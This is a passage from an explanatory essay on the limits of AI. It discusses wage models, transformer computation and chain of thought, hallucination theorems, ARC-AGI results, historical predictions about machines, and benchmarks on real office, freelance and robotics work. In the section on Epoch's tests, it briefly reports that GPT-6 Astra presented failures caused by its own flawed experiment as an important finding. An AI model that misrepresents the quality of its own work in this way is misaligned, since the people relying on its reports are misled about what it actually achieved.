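The top row resembles the past century in rich countries. Up to a point, faster automation helps workers because it makes more use of plentiful capital. Beyond that point, workers lose tasks faster than investment can raise the value of the tasks they keep. The percentages depend heavily on the assumed values and are not forecasts, but they show that an endless supply of human tasks is not enough to protect wages.

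Scarce materials can make workers worse off. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, investment eventually stalls and wages fall to the machine's level even in the unbounded case. This is compatible with Kording and Marinescu's view that scarce physical inputs can support wages, because the inputs are different. People can supply physical work themselves, so they gain when it is scarce, while scarce minerals benefit their owners.

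For the tasks people do now, the bounded case looks more plausible, because a finite brain already does all of them. New jobs need not change this. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job such as writing prompts for AI mostly recombines old abilities, like reading an answer and deciding whether to try again. Human work could still continue indefinitely if society reserved some of it for people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

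We can't tell from a bound when machines will reach it, though. The dates in the simulations come from Hinton's estimate, and the frontier would advance more slowly if chips, data or energy ran short. Measuring a task's difficulty by computation also assumes that somebody knows a method for the task and only needs a large enough computer to run it. If no known method can do the task, the date depends on a discovery, which is outside the model's scope.

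## Are the limits of today's language models limits of AI?

Critics consider several weaknesses of language models permanent, and some offer proofs. But a proof about a language model working alone may not apply once developers add something to it, such as a calculator.

### One token at a time

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token like this:

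1. It converts each token of the text so far into a list of *d* numbers.
2. In an operation called attention, it compares each token with the ones before it and mixes some of their information into that token's list.
3. A small network processes each list separately.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, each time in a new *layer* with its own settings.
5. From the last token's final list, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

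The software then adds the new token to the text and runs the process again. Each run is called a *pass*.

The amount of computation a language model does in one pass depends on its size and the length of the text, not on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured this on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. It performed about 109 billion operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the answer to an algebra puzzle. They estimate that a prompt of N tokens takes roughly N² × d operations, where d is the length of the vector that represents each token, because attention compares the tokens with one another.

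The fixed number of layers is a more serious restriction. Suppose a warehouse has five bays, and a log records each time the staff swap the contents of two of them. A person could work out where a parcel that starts in bay 1 ends up by going down the log line by line. A transformer can't do that in one pass, because each layer works on the whole log at once. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But longer logs need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed, so any given model will fail on a long enough log.

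*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier proofs that no better arrangement of the layers would help. The proofs hold even for a transformer with ideal settings, but like results about NP-hardness, they depend on an assumption that is widely believed and unproven.

### What writing out the steps adds

A model can get around this by writing down where the parcel is after each swap. Every token it writes becomes part of the text for the next pass, so each pass only has to deal with one more line of the log. If x₀ is the prompt and f(x) is the token the model produces after the text x, then

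xₖ₊₁ = xₖ · f(xₖ),

where the dot means "followed by". Researchers call the written steps a *chain of thought*. Models that developers have trained to write long ones before answering are known as reasoning models.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much these steps add for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot track the parcel through logs of every length |
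| About log n | Slightly more at best, but still cannot always tell whether one-way streets connect two places |
| About n | Can track the parcel, and do any other task that needs one reading and a fixed amount of memory |
| About n² | Can always tell whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any polynomial number | Can solve exactly the problems in P |

The last row means that, with enough written steps, a transformer can solve every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. It assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual design. It shows only that suitable settings exist, and training might not find them.

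Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical, since even a modest polynomial such as n³ gives a billion passes for an input of 1,000 tokens. A real model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so it would have to store the intermediate results of a very long computation elsewhere. But needing more computation and storage is different from being unable to do the task at all.

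### Are there tasks too complex for a language model?

Sikka and Sikka draw a much stronger conclusion from the fixed amount of computation. They argue that language models cannot carry out tasks above a certain complexity, and that this includes *agents*, systems in which a model takes actions to complete a task. The argument goes like this:

1. A model performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, whatever the prompt asks for.
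2. Some tasks need more operations than that. The time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, guarantees that such tasks exist.
3. A model cannot carry out those tasks correctly, although it may sometimes hit on the right answer by accident.
4. Checking an answer often takes as much computation as finding it, so a second model cannot reliably check the first one's work.

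The argument goes wrong at its first step, which counts the operations needed for a single token, although an answer can have thousands. In the small Llama model, each further token takes roughly 6 billion operations even if the software reuses earlier results, so writing 10,000 tokens takes nearly 600 times as much computation as reading the 17-token prompt. One of Sikka and Sikka's example tasks is to list every string of k symbols drawn from a set of two. For k = 10 there are 1,024 strings, and a model that writes them all out performs at least one pass of computation for each.

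Another of their examples, multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, doesn't exceed their threshold. The school method takes n³ multiplications, but a prompt that contains both tables must have at least 2n² tokens. With n = 100, the method takes a million multiplications, but the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² alone is at least 400 million.

Sikka and Sikka say that intuitively they don't expect reasoning models to overcome the limit, partly because the basic operation stays the same. It does stay the same, but a computer chip also does a fixed amount of work in each cycle, and computers do large calculations by running for many cycles. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that transformers can do the same.

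Their other reason is that the limit on how many tokens a model may write is far too low for many complex tasks. This is sometimes true. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves, and a model might well run out of tokens before writing them all. But a person making one move a second would need about 12 days, so a sensible worker would write a short program to print the moves. A language model with access to a computer can do the same.

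When a model uses a program in this way, most of the computation happens outside the model, where N² × d does not limit it. Sikka and Sikka mention composite systems as a way to reduce the problem, and add that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This is hard to reconcile with their claim about agents, which are usually composite systems.

Their argument about checking has a similar weakness. They say that confirming the shortest route through 20 cities means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, but that holds only because they exclude the bounds that real route planners use to avoid comparing every route.

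Mathematicians also have proof checkers, such as Lean, which are ordinary programs that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. A language model can use a huge amount of computation to search for a proof, and the checker will reject any proof that contains a wrong step. For example, researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove that any three-dimensional convex body can be covered by at most eight smaller copies of itself. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that the AI found the proof with minimal human involvement, and that another system based on the same model translated it into Lean.

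The search for a proof can also take far more than one pass. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours.

Sikka and Sikka's advice to be careful is still reasonable where there is no such checker. A model that answers a long calculation without working through it or running a program is probably guessing.

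### Are errors unavoidable?

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible but false statement. Several theorems seem to show that no model can avoid this completely, but they make different assumptions.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, assume that every question has exactly one right answer, given by a rule a computer could follow. They count any other answer as a hallucination, and prove that for every language model there is a rule under which it hallucinates. To construct this rule, they number all the questions, and the versions of the model that appear during training. They then define the right answer to question 1 as something version 1 doesn't say, the right answer to question 2 as something neither version 1 nor version 2 says, and so on. Version 5 is therefore wrong about question 5 and every later question, and more training only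 produces another version with the same problem.

This proof uses the same trick that defeats the software-testing tool, and it has the same weakness when applied to work. The right answers in the proof depend on what the model says, but a customer's account balance doesn't. The theorem shows that no model could be right under every possible rule, not that a model must be wrong about the questions a company asks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's abilities.

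The proof also applies to any program that answers questions, which makes it less useful for comparing designs. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites it as a reason models need outside aids, such as a search of reliable documents. But a language model combined with a calculator is still a program, so there is also a rule whose answers the combination cannot always give. An aid helps because it supplies information about the right answers in the real world. The theorem does not apply to a system that can look up the rule's answers.

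A language model can be wrong about infinitely many possible questions and still make almost no mistakes in practice. For example, it might be wrong about every question longer than 10,000 words, when only one question in a billion is that long. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument, and cautions against drawing practical conclusions too quickly from proofs that models must make infinitely many errors.

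*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proves a more practical theorem about models that learn to imitate the distribution of their training text, even if that text contains no errors. A model that produces only valid statements must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. The model's error rate when it writes is therefore at least twice its error rate when it judges whether a statement is valid, apart from some small corrections.

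That question can be impossible to answer from the data. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has hardly ever seen the date can only guess. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then by the theorem the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested another obscure fact by asking three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

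A person who had never seen the dissertation could not name it either, but would probably say so. A model can also learn to answer "I don't know", and whether it does depends partly on how developers score its answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so "I don't know" scores higher.

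In Xu and colleagues' set-up, "I don't know" is never the right answer, so it counts as an error.

Abstaining and looking things up only partly solve the problem of invented answers. An insurer's help line might receive 1,000 questions a day, 850 of which the policy documents answer. A system that quotes the relevant clause and passes the other 150 questions to a person need never invent an answer, but it answers only 85 percent of the questions. It also has to find the right clause and detect when there isn't one. Adam Kalai and colleagues say their analysis covers models that reason or search, and a model whose search finds nothing must still either guess or abstain.

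Some of this theory defines truth strangely. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an influential framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is a statement that can occur in the source of the training text. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. A correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination, so avoiding hallucination in this sense isn't always desirable.

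### Does AI need a new design?

Some researchers think that adding things to language models will not be enough. Yann LeCun has argued that a system which writes one token after another will drift away from the right answer, because every token is another chance to make a mistake. If each token has an independent probability e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

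(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of getting each token wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens will be right 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens will almost never be right.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that a mistake can never be undone. Reasoning models often go back and correct an earlier step. Adding a checker also raises the success rate. If each attempt has a 37 percent chance of success and the checker rejects every wrong answer, ten independent attempts will produce a correct answer 99 percent of the time.

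In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun also proposed giving machines a *world model*, an internal model that predicts the result of each possible action so that the machine can compare plans before it acts. The model would learn largely from observations such as video, and would predict the important features of a situation rather than every detail. For example, if a robot is about to push a glass towards the edge of a table, it needs to predict that the glass will fall, but not where each splinter will land.

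Other researchers emphasise *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own interactions with the world. A typical language model's settings are fixed once its developers release it. It can use the text it is given, but a year of answering an insurer's customers does not change the model itself, whereas a new employee would improve a great deal in that time.

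The usual reply is that developers have overcome earlier limits by adding to the existing design. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and developers later built it into the models. Written notes might similarly extend a model's memory by letting it read what it recorded earlier. Whether such additions are enough is an empirical question, and the ARC-AGI tests are a good source of evidence.

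### The ARC-AGI record

The AI researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI to measure how well a system picks up new skills rather than how much it has memorised. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The system must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

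In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Much smaller systems also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score in the annual competition, where systems must run offline, rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026.

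ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, comes much closer to testing for a world model. It puts the system into simple games without giving it any rules or even a goal. The system has to act, see what happens and work out how to win. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If the reference player needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25 percent, and if it needs 100 it scores 1 percent. The leading models all scored below 1 percent at launch, although people had solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

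A later analysis of 160 games seemed to support LeCun. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that models identified what individual actions did but failed to grasp how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by the sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent.

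Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. These are the results for OpenAI's models in two test set-ups:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and shortens old material when the record gets too long. On the lowest reasoning setting above "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent in the standard set-up and 98 percent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Memory seems to account for most of the difference.

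Some ways of adapting the set-up would be cheating. With instructions that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. But Chollet considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An employer would use such settings too. Even without them, 70 percent is far above the scores that made a missing world model look like the obvious explanation.

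Astra's notes suggest that it succeeded by recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned, in a shorthand it invented for the game. When ARC Prize let it run its own code in a separate test, it wrote one program to find a way through a maze, another to predict the patrols' movements, and a third to compare its predictions with what happened. Together, these programs do the job of a world model, though they don't follow the design LeCun proposed. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

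These games are much tidier than most work. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a definite end. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and in early 2027 it plans to release a fourth version to test whether systems can invent new ideas. LeCun's proposal might still be the better way to control a robot in a crowded kitchen.

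The evidence on continual learning is thinner. In a 141-hour run of the open-ended game Minecraft, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system had. It wrote itself reminders about its mistakes, such as having taken sugarcane for a monster. But after an explosion destroyed its equipment, it did little except farm potatoes for the next several hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. The notes helped it avoid repeating some errors, but not recover from this setback. One run can't show whether better notes would have been enough or whether the model itself would have had to change.

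### Is this still the same method?

Developers have moved on from the current method if that means a transformer that answers straight after reading the question. ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems a new technology on a par with the invention of large language models, and said that AGI would still need new ideas. But Astra looks like a continuation if the method is defined more broadly, as a large network that learns first from text and then by trial and reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's progress to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, the usual stages of building a language model.

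Astra can also write and run programs with explicit rules. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system with no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that explains a puzzle, and it solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the best neural entry from the 2025 competition, it reached 31.5 percent, more than either scored alone. People who always thought AI needed both neural networks and explicit rules could fairly cite today's agents as proof.

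What we call the method that passed ARC-AGI-3 matters less than how quickly the change came. Either way, the limits that showed up on the test were limits of a method, and developers got past most of them within months. A forecaster who had allowed ten years for a replacement design would have been far too late on this test.

The same additions may not work as quickly everywhere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, argued before Astra's release that mathematics suits these systems unusually well. Developers can generate any number of problems with known answers, and software can check the solutions. He doubted that success there would carry over to work that is hard to formalise, such as military strategy. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against him, because it isn't mathematics and gives no instructions. But like mathematics, a game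 has a clear measure of success, and a model can practise thousands of games in a day. A manager who hires someone may not find out for a year whether it was a good decision, and never learns how the other candidates would have done.

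## Which work was said to be beyond machines, and where does it stand now?

Since the 1950s, experts have said that machines would never do certain kinds of work, and many of those claims can now be checked. Several turned out to be wrong even though the reasons for them were good, usually because those reasons applied only to the methods of the day.

### The box in the pen

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his toy box after looking for it. A pen can be something to write with or an enclosure for small children, so a translator working into French has to choose between *stylo* and *parc*. The grammar fits both meanings, but readers choose the enclosure because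 they know roughly how big toy boxes and pens are.

Bar-Hillel thought that no imaginable program would let a computer make this choice. The machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite.

Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, and the Cyc project later showed how hard it is to write such knowledge down. But language models picked up much of it by learning to predict text, since what comes next in a story often depends on which kind of pen it is about. Today's models easily handle his example of John's toy box. He had found a limit of one method, translation by dictionary and grammar rules, and researchers needed more than half a century to get past it.

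In 2018, machine translation was also still weaker on whole articles than on single sentences. Microsoft researchers reported that year that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, based on ratings of one sentence at a time. When Samuel Läubli and colleagues later showed professional translators whole articles, the translators preferred the human versions.

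### Chess, and "any work a man can do"

Optimists made mistakes too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon forecast that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do," but in 1985 they still could not reliably tell a dog from a cat.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this confidence in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He pointed out that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Simon's own chess program. He argued that a good player sees which part of the board matters instead of working through the moves by rule, and that explicit rules cannot capture that kind of seeing. In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the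 forecast that a machine would do so within ten.

Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, without the skill that Dreyfus had described. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero came closer to that skill. It learned by playing against itself, and it judged positions so well that it beat a leading conventional program while examining only tens of thousands a second, compared with the other program's tens of millions. Dreyfus had a strong case against handwritten rules, but he underrated the other ways a machine could find a good move.

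Simon had seen programs prove theorems and play games, which people find hard, and he expected them to do the rest of human work too. Much of that work turned out to be harder for programs than theorems and games.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." In a 2014 paper, the economist David Autor called this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which tasks computers had taken over. A programmer has to state every step, so computers replaced people in bookkeeping and filing, where someone could write the rules down, but not in cooking or management, where workers can't fully explain how they do the job.

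Learning from examples weakened the paradox, as with the photographs of dogs, because nobody has to state the rule. Autor discussed this possibility in the same paper. He also reported that some researchers suspected learning machines might be right on average but keep missing the exceptions that matter most.

But machine learning still needs a clear measure of success, and people can recognise good work that no program can score. An editor may see at once that a chart is confusing, for example, yet be unable to write a test for it. Part of the paradox therefore remains, and it makes such work slower to automate. People learn this work from fairly few examples and vague feedback, though, so a machine might too.

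### Skills that only look easy

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that natural selection has had far longer to improve seeing and moving than abstract reasoning, which is new.

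An essay from the research organisation Epoch AI adds a second condition, that the skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. According to the essay, this is because communicating well gives an animal little advantage when the rest of its species does it badly.

Evolution can't have passed on these skills in finished form. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each, while the three billion letters of the human genome fill less than one gigabyte. Genes can therefore supply only the brain's general design, its way of learning and some basic instincts. If this is right, a child quickly learns to pick up a cup because it has a very good learning method and very good hands, and engineers might eventually match both. Moravec's paradox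 would then describe the order in which machines take over tasks, and would be no reason to expect a limit on what they can do.

The essay also proposes a rough way to predict that order, which it describes as speculative. The wider the gap between the best people and the typical person at a task, the sooner machines should manage it. Almost everyone walks about equally well, because evolution has removed most of the differences, but some people are many times better at mathematics than others with the same training. By this reasoning, machines should manage abstract research, programming and digital art early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late.

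### Three engineering bottlenecks

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how susceptible 702 US occupations were to automation. With a group of machine-learning experts, they first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model then learned how those labels depended on nine features of the job descriptions and gave every occupation a probability. The nine features stood for three "engineering bottlenecks":

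- *Perception and manipulation*: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped or awkward positions.
- *Creative intelligence*: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- *Social intelligence*: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and helping and caring for others.

Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99 percent probability of automation and recreational therapists 0.3 percent. About 47 percent of US employment was in occupations they rated above 70 percent. They were estimating only what might become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, but many people took the figure to mean that half of all jobs would soon disappear. They also rated whole occupations. Melanie Arntz and colleagues instead looked at the tasks that individual workers reported, and in a 2016 paper for the OECD they estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk.

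Frey and Osborne revisited the bottlenecks in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). By then they thought AI could do much more of the creative and social work that people do on a screen. They still expected face-to-face work to keep its value and robots to struggle in places that haven't been arranged for them.

### Creative intelligence

Mathematics is a good place to look for originality, because a new result is either correct or not. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take in a few numbers and return the same quantity of numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. An example is

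(x, y) → (x + y², y).

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. For the map (x, y) → (x + y², y), it equals 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), undoes it. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse when its determinant is a constant other than zero.

By July 2026, a mathematician using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking a counterexample only requires calculating the map's Jacobian determinant and finding two different inputs with the same output, because no map can then tell which input produced that output. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this counterexample is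 extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Simon and Newell also predicted in 1958 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, but it took decades longer.

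AI does less well when it has to choose the question. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study in which more than 40 researchers followed 936 AI agents for 12 weeks. People set broad themes, mostly in AI research, and the agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote 936 papers. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. About 89 percent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 percent of the agents'.

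The study supports the claim that machines are less original than researchers when nobody gives them a target. It doesn't support the stronger claim that machines only rearrange what they have read, because twenty percent of 936 papers would still be about 187 with something new in them.

They can also struggle when the goal is clear but they need a new idea to reach it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain. This was an early test with only one human invention for comparison, which may have been unusually good.

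A fundamental limit on what AI can do in creative work therefore looks very unlikely. The remaining gap seems to come partly from training methods, since developers can automatically reward a correct proof but have no comparable way to score whether a question is worth asking.

### Perception and manipulation

Robots are still behind, as Moravec would have expected, but they are improving quickly. In the RoboDojo benchmark, an AI system uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, against 27.6 for Fable 5.1 and 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On Ember-0, another robotics benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 percent, up from a previous best of 20, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

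Fable 5.2, a general model, beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic also showed it operating real robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model has improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. Some of what a model learns from other tasks evidently helps it control robots.

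Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts with 96 percent success on live production lines at Mercedes-Benz, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 parts in a shift would fail on about 40, and someone would have to deal with them. A car factory is also orderly, and engineers can arrange the work there to suit the machine, whereas a plumber has to work under whatever sink the customer has.

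Scores that double from one model to the next are what we would expect if the limit is only a matter of scientific and engineering pace. But we can't tell from them how long it will take to raise a 96 percent success rate to one at which nobody has to stand by, or when robot hands as good as a plumber's will be cheap.

### Social intelligence

Persuasion was one of Frey and Osborne's measures of social intelligence, and machines matched people at it fairly early. Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 in which 900 people held short online debates with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political views, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the comparisons that were not a tie. Judges in the Finnish experiment could not reliably identify the machine, even without a time limit.

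The newest evidence on whether AI can work out what a client wants is mixed. thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at judging what the user wanted. Every, a 30-person company, tried the model on its own writing, design and coding, and none of the testers switched back to it. Yet it far outscored all other models on a set of tests that includes healthcare and insurance tasks, with 37.6 percent against 9.3 percent for Fable 5.2, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

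One blogger's collection of opinions is weak evidence, but the same users often prefer other current models, which suggests that the problem isn't common to all machines. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, blame OpenAI's training, which they think relied too heavily on trial and reward and used poor examples. If they are right, the limit is a matter of pace and probably won't last long.

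Typed conversation leaves out most of what a recreational therapist does, though. The therapist also has to use their hands and notice when a patient is getting tired, and some patients will want a person however capable the machine is. We can therefore learn little from the chat evidence about the occupation that Frey and Osborne considered safest.

### Tests on real work

Frey and Osborne inferred how hard jobs were from descriptions of them. Several groups now give AI systems actual assignments and check whether the results are good enough to use.

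In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. None met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

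In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but crammed so much into one chart that it was hard to read.

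The top score in that round was also 65 percent, and Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work. A piece of work usually has to meet all its requirements. Suppose an assignment has ten, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
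| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard, but the table shows how a model can improve a lot while almost all of its work still needs correction, and then become useful rather suddenly. This has already happened with one of Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed it from the test. "None on any task" therefore leaves out a task that AI had already learned to do.

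Office work shows the same difference between meeting most requirements and meeting all of them. In June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave models projects that would take several weeks, with information scattered over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3 percent of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. A busy manager could easily overlook the stronger models' mistakes.

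The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that a project counts as automated only if human evaluators rate the AI's work at least as highly as a paid professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began. Within eight months, in July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

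Scores are highest in software, as one would expect from the essay on Moravec's paradox. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades changes to a program on whether the person in charge of the project would accept them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Kan and colleagues report scores of 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4 percent for Fable 5.2 on GDPx, a set of 206 expert tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. The top score was 12 percent when the test came out on November 1. Safety filters lower some of these results by stopping models from attempting certain tasks in biology and computer security.

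These percentages don't measure how much human work AI can do. People who design such tests look for tasks that most models fail, so that they can tell the best models apart.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Another measure of progress is the length of the tasks AI can finish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length at the stricter standard of 80 percent success had reached about four hours by early 2026.

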